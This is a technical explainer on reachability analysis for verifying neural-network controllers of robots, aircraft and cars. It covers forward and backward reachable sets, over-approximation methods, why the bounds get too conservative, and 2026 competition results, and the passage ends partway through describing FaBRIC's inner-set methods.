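# Reachability analysis for learned controllers, and why its safety bounds become too loose among pedestrians

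## What a reachable set proves about a learned controller

Reachability analysis is a group of methods from control theory for working out where a machine could end up. It covers whole regions of states rather than single runs. An analyst takes a region the machine might start from and computes every state it could reach. The analyst can also work backward from a collision to find every state that could lead to one.

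Reachability analysis is now also used on learned controllers, which are neural networks that learn from examples or by trial and error to steer an aircraft, a car or a robot. Nobody wrote down the rules such a network follows, so they can't be checked line by line. Engineers usually test the network many times instead, but this covers only the starting states they try. A reachable set can cover all the starting states at once, with a proof. The proof holds only under certain conditions, and its errors make the result too cautious. This may matter little in an empty corridor, but among pedestrians it can leave a robot almost no room to move.

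### The closed loop in symbols

Take a delivery robot driving down a corridor. Its state x is the list of numbers that matter for where it goes next: how far along it is, how far off the middle line, its heading, its speed. At each control step a neural network π, the controller, turns the state into a command u = π(x), say a steering angle. Everything the controller does not choose, such as a bump in the floor (and, later on, the people in the corridor), enters as a disturbance w. The analyst assumes that w always stays inside a bounded set W, the disturbance bound. A model f of the robot's motion then gives the next state:

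xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), wₜ), with wₜ in W.

The closed loop is the controller, the machine and the surroundings treated as one system that evolves by this rule. The problem also specifies a start region I, a set A of unsafe states (here, contact with a wall), and a horizon of T steps. The safety claim is that for every start in I and every sequence of disturbances in W, the state stays out of A at every step from 0 to T. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, set up the problem in nearly this form and also require the system to reach a goal. Only the avoidance requirement matters here.

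A claim of this kind is a regional bound: one statement that covers every start in the region, including the ones nobody tried.

### What testing misses

The difference is clearest in a study that used both methods, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). It examined a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid other aircraft, in a version where 45 small neural networks replace a very large lookup table. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. Batches averaged about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were closing vertically, so the great majority of batches in the second situation had none. A search over regions, working backward from near-collisions, usually found an unsafe case in under a minute.

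The failures found by random simulation were also unrepresentative. In 150 million simulated encounters with vertically closing aircraft, no failure involved an own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the regional search found one at 964. Someone who saw only the simulation results could easily have concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

Taking more samples does not reliably fix this. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, simulated a rover with an inaccurate estimate of its own position and ran 10,000 random trajectories from every state on a grid. The sampling results had settled after a tenth of the runs, which normally indicates that the sample is large enough, but they still missed many unsafe states that a worst-case computation found. This is probably because a collision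 from those states requires a series of errors in the same direction, which independent random draws seldom produce.

Sampling is still useful because it estimates how often failures occur under an assumed mix of encounters, which a regional bound does not do.

Proving a property of the network by itself is another shortcut, and it looks more rigorous than it is. Much of the early work on the aircraft system proved properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn". Proving this for every input in a region doesn't show whether the aircraft collide, because that depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the network commands a second later. Only an analysis of the closed loop can find failures like one of Bak and Tran's counterexamples, a tail chase in which the own aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when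 the system commands a turn that takes it back in.

### Errors on one side only

The forward reachable set Rₜ is the set of states the closed loop could be in after t steps, from any start in I and under any disturbance in W. The backward reachable sets contain the states from which some allowed disturbance could carry the closed loop into A. The robot is safe if no Rₜ up to the horizon overlaps A or, equally, if no backward set overlaps I.

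Nobody can compute these sets exactly for systems of practical interest. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the leading tools for bounding neural networks, calls the exact computation intractable in general for nonlinear systems controlled by a neural network. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*.

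So analysts instead compute an over-approximation, a set R̂ₜ that certainly contains Rₜ and may be larger. If R̂ₜ does not overlap A, this proves that Rₜ doesn't either, because Rₜ lies inside R̂ₜ. If R̂ₜ does overlap A, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may include states the robot can reach or only states added by the over-approximation.

A toy version of the corridor shows how easily the surplus does this. It tracks only the robot's offset y from the middle line, in centimetres. The network has learned to steer halfway back at each step, so u = −y/2. A bump w then moves the robot by up to 5 in either direction, so the next offset is y + u + w. The robot starts within 20 of the middle and touches a wall at 50. The largest offset it can truly reach shrinks from 20 to 15 after one step and to 12.5 after two.

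A looser calculation ignores how the steering command depends on the offset. From offsets up to 20, the command can be up to 10 in either direction. If any offset can be paired with any command, the next offset could be 20 + 10 + 5 = 35, and the one after that could be 35 + 17.5 + 5 = 57.5, which is past the wall. Both this calculation and the earlier one are sound, meaning that they include every state the robot can reach. But the looser one also pairs a robot on the far left with a command to steer further left, which this network never gives. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, criticizes methods that bound the commands first and then apply the extremes from every state for the same reason.

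### Safe, unsafe and undecided

An analysis can therefore end in three ways. "Proved safe" means that the over-approximation does not overlap A. "Proved unsafe" needs separate evidence, normally a specific starting state and sequence of disturbances that lead to A. If the analysis proves neither, the result is undecided.

Bak and Tran distinguished between failing to prove a system safe and showing that it is unsafe. Their method analyses a version of the system that rounds its inputs before the networks run. When that version failed, they took a starting state from the failing region and replayed it on the original networks. They called the original unsafe only if the replay also ended in a near-collision. The repair procedure of Kresse and colleagues, which looks for small changes that would let a controller pass, can return "unknown", and they state that a controller without a certificate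 may still be safe. The colours on plots can be misleading on this point. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) labels white states "assured to be safe" and black states "undetermined" in its figures, but calls the black regions unsafe in the accompanying text.

### What the proof is conditional on

A controller is proved safe only under the proof's assumptions, which are the model f, the disturbance bound W, the start region I, the horizon T and correct sensing. A proof in discrete steps also covers only the instants at which the steps fall. For the delivery robot, each of these assumptions can fail in ordinary ways.

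Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the corridor. In the model f, the robot grips a dry floor, but the real robot slides, and its next state lies outside the computed set. The theorem still holds for the model, but it no longer covers the real robot. The same thing can happen if W is too small, for example if the analyst allowed for shoves of up to 5 centimetres and a passing trolley delivers one of 15. Some disturbances, such as bell-curve noise, have no largest value, so no finite bound is strictly right. Everett suggests cutting the noise off at a chosen confidence level, and the guarantee then holds only at that confidence.

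The assumption about the start region fails if somebody sets the robot down 30 centimetres off the middle line. The robot may still manage from there, but the proof covers only starts within 20 centimetres. The aircraft study shows how much the choice of region can matter. The system was unsafe over the full range of speeds. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe in about 32 minutes when they restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. In the band just below, from 950 to 1,000, they found a near-collision with the original networks.

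A proof that covers seven seconds does not rule out the robot drifting into the wall in the eighth. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller for an unlimited horizon if the computed set at some step lies inside the set at the step before and no set so far has touched A, because every later set must then stay inside that earlier set. The toy robot passes this test at the first step, because offsets within 20 lead to offsets within 15.

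Of the conditions the proof depends on, sensing has the best evidence on what happens when it fails. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer a small racing car between hallway walls using laser distance readings. They used a verification tool to try to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. The tool finished the proof for seven of the twelve controllers that used 21 laser beams. They then tested each controller in ten runs with the real car in a real hallway. With most of the shiny surfaces covered, the seven controllers with a proof avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs. With the surfaces uncovered, five of the seven each avoided the walls in nine of ten runs. The other two succeeded in two runs and none, and four of the five controllers without a proof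 did better than either.

Ten runs per controller is a small sample. The proofs were correct, but the analysts' model of the laser left out reflected beams, which make it look as if there were no wall in the beam's direction.

Reachability analysis can include sensing error by treating it as another disturbance. Lin and colleagues did this for an aircraft that taxis by camera. They used simulated runway images to bound the camera network's errors, and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within a bound that covers 99.68 per cent of those observed. With a bound that covers 99.7 per cent, the same controller was unsafe. This approach improves on assuming perfect sight, and it quantifies the assumption about sensing error. But the proof does not cover the roughly three in a thousand observed errors that fall outside the bound.

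Checking only at discrete time steps can miss a collision between them. A robot that is clear of a door frame at one step and the next may have clipped it in between. Bak and Tran acknowledge that they check for near-collisions only once a second. At the top speeds they allow, two aircraft meeting head-on close 2,400 feet in that second. The near-collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so in principle they could pass through it between checks. Computing all the states visited between steps, as Kresse and colleagues do, fixes this but produces larger sets.

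### Conservatism

A robot that acts only when it has a proof of safety must treat undecided cases as forbidden. Conservatism is the share of safe cases that the analysis does not prove safe. If S is the set of safe states and P is the part of S that the analysis proves safe, the conservatism is 1 − |P|/|S|, where the bars stand for volume. For actions, it is the share of safe actions that the robot has to rule out.

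Nobody knows S, but researchers can compare two sound methods. Lin and colleagues tested their own method against NNV, a widely used verification tool, on a simulated rover approaching only one obstacle, round and stationary. They measured the volume of states that each method could not prove safe. NNV's volume was 1.9 times theirs at a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times theirs at two and a half seconds. Given the total volume of positions and headings in the test, NNV left undecided at least 2 per cent of the safe states at the shorter horizon and at least 22 per cent at the longer one. These are lower limits because the tighter method also errs on the cautious side.

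Conservatism can also make verification results worse as control improves. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed another taxiing aircraft while varying how often its controller acts. Acting more often usually improves control, but the share of states they could verify fell from 90 per cent at one command per second to 76 per cent at ten and zero at a hundred. The aircraft is unlikely to have become that much more dangerous. More commands per second mean more steps of analysis for the same stretch of time, and each step adds error.

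Their alternative, which treats the controller as acting continuously, brought the share back up to 84 per cent. That figure deserves some caution because it relies on simple linear approximations of the network. When they used verification tools to check whether the approximations were accurate enough, the results were inconclusive for around 80 per cent of the cells they had divided the states into.

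## Forward reachable sets: how they are computed and why they swell

At each step, a reachability tool takes a set containing every state the closed loop could be in now and computes a set containing every state it could be in one step later. Any excess in the first set carries over into the second, and the calculation usually adds more. This is why ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could verify less of their taxiing aircraft's behaviour when its controller acted more often.

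### No exact method for every case

An exact calculation would have no surplus, but it isn't always possible. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some state in a start region leads to a target region, with no limit on the number of steps. This holds even when the machine being controlled is trivial. Their controllers were networks of ReLU units, a very common building block that passes on its input if positive and otherwise outputs zero.

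The proof shows that a network in a loop can run two-counter machines, which are programs with numbered lines and two counters. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is at zero. Even for programs this simple, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the program ever stops.

Schilling and Zimmermann built a network that executes one line of such a program. It takes the line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after the line has run. The machine's next state is just the network's output, so each pass through the loop executes one more line, and the state enters the target region exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could decide reachability for every network could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

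Nobody would steer a robot with a network like this. The theorem rules out a method that works for every controller, but some controllers can still be proved safe, as the toy corridor robot was for an unlimited horizon. Schilling and Zimmermann also found a partial method for a class of machines that includes linear motion with switches between modes, which is enough to describe adaptive cruise control. The method checks whether the target is reachable in one step, then in two, and so on. It eventually stops if the target is reachable, but otherwise it runs forever. When the target is a collision, the method would therefore eventually detect every unsafe controller, but it could never confirm that a controller is safe.

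With a fixed horizon, the method can stop at the last step, and the difficulty becomes computing time. A ReLU network acts as a different linear function for each combination of units that are on and off. Fifty units have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Usually far fewer occur, but each can cut the set into another piece, and every piece has to go through the network again at the next step. Schilling and Zimmermann note that even for a single pass through a network, deciding whether an output region is reachable is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take explosively longer as the network grows.

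### One update, step by step

Practical tools therefore over-approximate, so that their errors fall on one side only. One update usually goes like this:

1. Enclose the current set in a shape that is easy to compute with, such as a box that has a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.
2. Bound the network over that shape. The bounds can be two numbers for each command, or two linear functions of the state that the command always lies between.
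3. Push the states and the command bounds through the model f, together with the disturbance bound W.
4. Enclose the result in the same kind of shape, and start again.

Even without the bumps, the toy corridor robot shows what can go wrong. Let x be its offset from the middle line, scaled so that the start region is [−1, 1]. The controller is u = −0.5x and the next offset is x′ = x + u, so the true offset halves at each step. After ten steps the robot is within about 0.001 of the middle.

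Now suppose the tool uses plain intervals. From x in [−1, 1] it computes u in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two intervals gives x′ in [−1.5, 1.5]. As in the looser corridor calculation, the tool has lost the dependence of u on x, so it pairs x = 1 with u = 0.5. It keeps only the new interval, so the next step also starts from offsets between 0.5 and 1.5, which the robot cannot reach in this step. The bound grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step and is about ±57.7 after ten steps.

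The bound after ten steps is about 59,000 times too wide. Losing the dependence once makes it three times too wide, and each step re-encloses the result and loses the dependence again, so the factor grows to 3¹⁰. The bound is still sound, but it grows without limit even though the controller steadily brings the robot back to the middle.

Some of the growth is real, and a better enclosure can remove only the surplus. If bumps can move the robot by up to 0.1 at each step, the true offset settles within ±0.2, not at zero. The set of places a pedestrian could be also widens with time, because nothing in the usual models steers the pedestrian back.

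### What the main enclosures keep and what they cost

Intervals are the enclosure that needs the least computation. They store only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, and no relations between quantities. Other enclosures need more computation because they store some of those relations.

**Linear relaxations** replace each ReLU unit with two straight lines that its output always lies between. If the unit's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the unit is linear and the relaxation adds no error. If the input could have either sign, the lines leave a gap. For example, for inputs in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5.

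Two ReLU units are enough to build the toy controller, because −0.5x = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). Replacing the units with the lines shows that u lies between −0.5x − 0.25 and −0.5x + 0.25. The next offset is then between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so it stays within ±0.75. The bound now shrinks at every step, as the true set does. It shrinks by a quarter each time and reaches about ±0.056 after ten steps, which is still nearly 60 times too wide but about a thousand times tighter than the interval result.

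The gap between the lines widens in proportion to the range of inputs. An already swollen set therefore produces looser bounds on the network, which make the set swell further. This feedback is probably much of the reason computed sets often look reasonable for a while and then grow rapidly.

CROWN, a widely used method, combines the lines for all of a network's units into one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. It works backward from the output, so the lines it picks for each unit depend on how later layers use that unit's output.

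**Zonotopes** also keep the relations between variables, by expressing them in terms of shared numbers. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example, x is a single such number ξ and u is −0.5ξ, so their sum is exactly 0.5ξ. Linear maps cause no error, but each ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative adds a new vector, so a network with 128 units could add 128 vectors at every step. Tools therefore have to merge vectors from time to time, which brings back some surplus.

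The tool JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network, while CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the multipliers, so they can follow curved sets (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

**Taylor models** are mostly used for the machine's motion, which is continuous between commands and rarely linear. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that is guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. For each short stretch of time, the tool builds a polynomial that approximates the motion, guesses an error interval, and runs the guess through the equations of motion once. If the resulting interval fits inside the guess, the guess was valid. Otherwise the tool enlarges the guess and tries again. The result covers every instant in the stretch, so the analysis can't miss a collision between two control steps.

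Tracking each variable with a full cubic polynomial takes a lot of memory and computation because the polynomial has so many terms. In 12 state variables and time it has 560 terms, and in 72 state variables and time it has 70,300. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) avoids this by keeping only linear terms and, optionally, products of a state variable with time, so storage grows with the square of the number of variables.

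Shen and Chou also point out that some earlier tools, which used Taylor models for the motion and linear bounds for the network, turned the Taylor model into plain intervals before passing it to the network. That discards the relations the Taylor model was meant to preserve. Shen and Chou instead require the network's lower and upper bounds to have the same slope. A pair of parallel bounds is itself a linear Taylor model, so the same representation can be used throughout the loop.

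### Splitting the start region and joining the steps

With any enclosure, the analyst can split the start region into pieces, analyse each piece separately and take the union of the results. For the two-unit network, a single cut at zero makes the relaxation exact, because both units' inputs have a known sign on each side of the cut. The bound after ten steps is then the true ±0.001.

Splitting helps plain intervals much less. Each piece grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step, so a hundred equal pieces give about ±0.58 after ten steps, and it takes about a thousand to match what linear relaxation achieves with no splitting. A thousand pieces are manageable in one dimension, but cutting every dimension of a 12-state system in half gives 4,096 pieces, and cutting every dimension into ten gives a trillion.

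The other fix is to analyse several steps at once and enclose the result only at the end. In the example, the tenth offset is x/1,024, and enclosing that once gives the true bound.

In one dimension an interval can describe a connected set exactly, so all the excess in the example comes from the lost dependence. In two or more dimensions, the shape of the enclosure adds excess too. Suppose the closed loop only rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, starting from a square with its sides along the axes. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest box around it with sides along the axes is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. If the tool draws a new box around the previous one at every step, the box is 16 times too wide after eight steps, when the true set is back where it started. If the tool analyses the eight rotations together, as one full turn, there is no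 error.

Analyzing several steps jointly takes a lot of computation for networks because the combined calculation contains a copy of the network for every step. Shen and Chou compared their step-by-step method with a version of CROWN that bounds all ten steps jointly, on 128 random start regions. The joint analysis gave slightly tighter sets, but the step-by-step method was about 100 times faster. The test used an untrained network that predicted motion, so joint analysis might tighten the sets more for a trained controller that pulls states together.

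### Linear programs against semidefinite programs

Researchers faced an early choice between a tight calculation on the whole region and a fast one on many pieces of it. In 2021 a leading method for systems with learned controllers was Reach-SDP, which solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose unknown is a matrix. It gave fairly tight sets but was too slow to run while a robot was moving. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the semidefinite program with a much simpler calculation.

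Their basic method applies to machines with linear dynamics, x′ = Ax + Bu + c plus noise. CROWN first supplies two linear functions of the state that bound the command from above and below. To find the largest possible value of one state variable, the method uses the upper function for commands that push the variable up and the lower function for commands that push it down. Substituting these into the dynamics gives a linear expression, Mx + n, where n also includes the worst-case noise.

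Maximising that expression over the current set is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. If the set is a box with centre x̊ and half-widths ε, the maximum is |M|ε + Mx̊ + n. Using this formula instead of a solver made the calculation about ten times faster and gave the same bounds. For the toy robot with its exact linear controller, M is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the formula correctly halves the width of the set.

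On an unsplit region these bounds are looser than the semidefinite ones. Everett and colleagues used part of the time they saved to split the region, either into an even grid or adaptively. One adaptive version first simulates runs from random starting states, whose extremes show roughly how wide the true sets are. It then repeatedly picks the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated one and cuts that piece in half. Simulation only guides where to cut, so the proof doesn't depend on it.

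Linear bounds and splitting together reduced conservatism fivefold in 150 times less computing time than the semidefinite method. The comparison fairly tests what an engineer can get for a given amount of computing, but it doesn't show that linear bounds are better for each region, because the tightening came from splitting. Splitting also gets harder as the number of state variables rises. Everett and colleagues reported a run on a system with 270 states, but they tested nonlinear dynamics separately, and a problem's difficulty depends on much more than its number of states.

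### Larger systems and longer horizons

Shen and Chou's method runs on a graphics processor, which can analyse many pieces at the same time. In one test, splitting the start region into eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed set from 92 to 28 and raised the run time only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

The largest system tested was a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, in which a spring-like force pulled each aircraft towards the centre of the swarm. The calculation allowed for small errors in the starting positions and velocities and covered 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. Along the position axes, the computed set was on average 1.37 times as large as the region covered by 100,000 simulated flights. The true excess can't be larger, because simulated flights never cover more than the true set. The calculation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a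 single quadrotor. This is good evidence that a large number of state variables need not make the calculation slow or the set loose, but it is weaker evidence about learned controllers, since the main text describes the swarm's dynamics but no network steering it.

The computed sets were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. Without splitting, the computed range of positions for the tip of the arm was 1.75 times the simulated range along one axis and 1.96 times along the other. With 512 pieces, the ratios were still 1.53 and 1.44. The sets may have been harder to keep tight because an error in one joint moves every part of the arm beyond it.

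Longer horizons caused the most trouble. For a single quadrotor with a network controller, the median computed volume was 1.9 times the simulated volume at the basic horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These medians understate the problem because they exclude the 42 per cent of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the three starting angles into eight pieces in total reduced the share of infinite runs to 24 per cent and the median at the longest horizon to 6.2. A planner that got an infinite set in about a quarter of its queries would still need a fallback.

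### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, runs several tools on the same problems and hardware. For the 2026 round on neural-network controllers, Sasaki and colleagues report results for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the best result any tool achieved on each benchmark. "Proof" means at least one tool proved the requirement for the whole start region, and "violation" means a tool found a run that breaks it.

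| Benchmark | States | Horizon (seconds) | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | Proof |
| Aircraft avoidance by climbing or descending | 3, plus the last advice | 10 | Proof in 3 of 8 cases, violation in 5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 | Proof for all three controllers |
| Car steering to a goal | 4 | 10 | Proof |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 | Proof for one controller, violation for the other |
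| Robot passing an obstacle | 4 | 6 | Proof for both controllers |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 | Proof for a smaller start region only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Undecided |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 | Proof |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 | Proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 | Proof |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 | Violation |

The tools settled ten of the twelve problems, although for the aircraft they used a simplified pilot who always picks the middle or the worst of the allowed accelerations. None of the controllers had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The tools could settle almost the same problems as in 2025, and the main progress was that JuliaReach had become faster on several of them.

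Sasaki and colleagues classify each result as verified, falsified or unknown, and list no time-outs. The tools returned every unknown result within 100 seconds, so they probably failed because their sets had become too wide, not because they ran out of time.

The cart-and-pole system has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA could prove the requirement only with the start region shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension.

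Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its safety rule, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on distance. But two results suggest that swelling was at least part of the problem. CORA's computed set exploded over time while the simulated runs looked stable, and JuliaReach proved that the rule held once the range of starting velocities was halved.

Results for the quadrotor depended heavily on the tool. CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a start region a hundred times narrower than the full one in each of six dimensions.

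How a controller is trained can matter as much. The obstacle benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, one with standard training on single points and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller but only 2.3 seconds for the other, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. Shen and Chou took a similar approach, penalising large reachable sets during training. Their networks had much tighter sets but performed slightly worse on ordinary runs. These methods do not weaken the guarantee, but they only work if the controller can still be retrained.

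One disagreement between tools came from how they modeled the controller, not from their enclosures. Three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its requirement, while immrax found a violation. The benchmark's controller acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax treats controllers as acting continuously, and under that assumption the same network brings the pendulum into its safe range too late. Immrax's result on attitude control is unclear because the report's table lists a violation, while its text describes a proof.

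Only three of the benchmarks involve another vehicle, and in all three its behavior is known in advance. The lead car in the cruise-control problem brakes on a fixed command, the intruding aircraft flies straight and level, and the target spacecraft in the docking problem is passive.

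## Backward reachable sets of a given controller

A forward analysis tracks the whole start region through every step, including states that never come near an obstacle. A backward analysis can leave those states out by starting from the obstacle, as Bak and Tran did with near-collisions between aircraft. A trained controller has two kinds of backward set, and confusing them can invalidate a safety proof.

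### May-sets and must-sets

Let next(x, t) be the set of all states the closed loop could be in t steps after state x, under any allowed disturbances. For a target set X, Akinwande and colleagues define:

- the may-set, which contains every x for which next(x, t) overlaps X. At least one allowed sequence of disturbances carries the closed loop into X.
- the must-set, which contains every x for which next(x, t) lies entirely inside X. Every allowed sequence of disturbances ends there.

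Suppose the one-dimensional robot from the previous section, whose network commands u = −0.5x, is subject to a disturbance w of up to 0.1 in either direction, so its next offset is 0.5x + w. The target is the interval [1, 1.5]. Some allowed w puts the robot in the target if 0.5x is between 0.9 and 1.6, so the one-step may-set is [1.8, 3.2]. Every allowed w puts it there only if 0.5x is between 1.1 and 1.4, so the must-set is [2.2, 2.8]. Without any disturbance, both sets would be [2, 3]. With disturbances of up to 0.3 in either direction, the must-set would be empty, because the next offset could vary by 0.6 and the target is only 0.5 wide.

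Suppose the target is an obstacle and the robot starts at 1.9. Its next offset could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.05, so it might collide. But 1.9 is outside the must-set, so an analyst who used the must-set to find dangerous starts would miss it. If the target is a charging station instead, a robot at 1.9 might stop short of it, even though 1.9 is in the may-set.

The two proofs also need errors in opposite directions. To rule out a collision, the analyst shows that the start region does not overlap the may-set. A computed may-set that is too large can only cause a false alarm, but one that is too small could leave out a dangerous start, so this proof needs an over-approximation, which Akinwande and colleagues call an outer set. To prove that the robot reaches a goal, the analyst shows that the start region lies inside the must-set. A computed must-set that is too large could include starts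 from which the robot can miss the goal, so this proof needs an under-approximation, or inner set.

The backward proof of reaching a goal is also stricter than the forward one because it requires trajectories from every starting state to be in the goal at the same step, while the forward proof lets them arrive at different times.

### Getting round a network that has no inverse

A network's layers generally have no inverse, so a backward set usually can't be computed by simply undoing the network layer by layer. If a ReLU unit outputs zero, its input could have been zero or any negative number. A layer's weights can also merge inputs. If the layer passes on only the sum of two inputs, that sum is not enough to recover them.

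Albool and Shoukry (2026) point out in *BernBRS* that the set of inputs that map to a simple output region is often non-convex and split into separate pieces. Exact methods must track these pieces. In one such method, from *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the set grows with the number of ReLU units that could be either on or off.

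Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, found a way to compute outer sets without inverting anything. Their method is for machines with linear dynamics:

1. Ignore the network and find a box around every state from which some permitted command could reach the target. This only requires the limits on the commands. Everett and colleagues note that such a set is also useful when the controller is a black box or does not exist yet.
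2. Relax the network over this box of candidates, using CROWN to get two linear functions that its command always lies between.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among candidates that some command between the two functions would carry into the target. This takes two linear programs per variable and gives a smaller box.
4. Use the smaller box as the new target and repeat for the step before.

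If commands in the one-dimensional example can be at most 2 in either direction, the candidate offsets range from −1.1 to 3.6. Over that range, bounding each of the network's two ReLU units between a pair of parallel lines shows that the command is within about 0.42 of −0.5x. The offsets that could reach the target under this bound are roughly [0.96, 3.6], which contains the true may-set of [1.8, 3.2] but is almost twice as wide.

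At this point, the method of Rober and colleagues would move on to the preceding step. A second pass over the same step would fix the problem completely, because every remaining candidate is positive. The relaxation is then exact, and the result is [1.8, 3.2]. *DRIP* (2022) introduced this repeated shrinking for linear dynamics.

### What the early methods could prove

Rober and colleagues tested two versions of their method on a system with two state variables and a network of ten ReLU units. With the basic version, the last backward set had 23 times the area of the tightest box around the true set, which they estimated by simulation. The refined version also requires each candidate to pass through all the later sets on its way to the target. It reduced the ratio to 3.7, cutting the excess area by 88 per cent, but took 2.5 times as long. Their claim of "up to 88%" less conservatism comes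 from this comparison between two versions of the same method on a very small problem.

Their obstacle example is better evidence for working backward. They trained a network to steer a ground robot around an obstacle, and chose a start region from which some runs pass above it and others below. The forward method of Everett and colleagues encloses all the runs in a single box at each step. A box that covers both branches also covers the obstacle between them, so the forward analysis could not prove safety.

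The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle for all nine steps and never touched the start region, which proved that the robot was safe. This took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the inconclusive forward analysis. Splitting the start region might make the forward analysis conclusive, but only if the cut followed the line where the network switches from one side to the other, which would be hard in practice.

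Splitting also has limits in backward analysis. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) reports that splitting the candidate region more finely eventually stops helping, because the network bounds for the later steps must still hold over the whole of each later set. Splitting the target as well keeps those later sets small. On the same two-state system, this reduced the excess nearly tenfold for the same computing time.

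A backward set can also show where a controller is faulty. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to nonlinear motion and analysed a robot whose network outputs a heading between 0 and 2π. When the robot is to the right of the obstacle, it should keep heading right, so the output should be near 0 just above the centre line and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, so somewhere in between it outputs π, which sends the robot straight back towards the obstacle.

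The backward sets revealed this fault by stretching to the right. The start region was on the left, so the proof of safety still held. If the designers had measured headings from −π to π, the fault would have occurred during the robot's approach to the obstacle, and the system would have been unsafe.

### Outer and inner sets in FaBRIC

In early 2026, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* noted that there was still no scalable algorithm that solves the backward problem directly. FaBRIC, published that March by Akinwande and colleagues, computes inner and outer approximations of the solution for nonlinear systems and combines them with forward analysis.

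FaBRIC computes outer sets with mixed-integer linear programs, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 records whether a ReLU unit is off or on, so the program can represent the network's bends directly instead of approximating them with a pair of lines. The nonlinear motion is harder to represent, so FaBRIC encloses it between upper and lower bounds made of flat pieces.

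The solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among states that could enter the target, which takes two programs per variable. If the solver runs out of time, the limit it has proved so far is still valid, but the box is larger than necessary.

At first, only the operating domain limits the candidates. This is the range of states in which the designers expect the machine to stay. That range can be far too wide, which also makes the bounds on the motion loose. A procedure called DRiPy therefore takes the box it has just computed as the new domain, rebuilds the bounds over it and solves again. In the tests, it stopped when a round shrank the volume by less than about 1 per cent, or after ten rounds. DRiPy extends the shrinking idea of *DRIP* to nonlinear motion and, unlike the method of Rober and colleagues, needs no limits on the commands.

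Inner sets need a different approach, because a box around the must-set would include states from which the machine can miss the goal. FaBRIC looks for a large box inside the outer set and computes its forward reachable set. If the over-approximated forward set fits inside the goal, every state in the box must reach the goal. There are three ways to choose the box:

- **SHARP** shrinks the outer box towards its centre, by a separate factor in each dimension, until the forward set fits. In the one-dimensional example it would shrink [1.8, 3.2] around 2.5 and arrive at exactly [2.2, 2.8]. It needs many forward calculations, and it cannot find a good box that is off centre.
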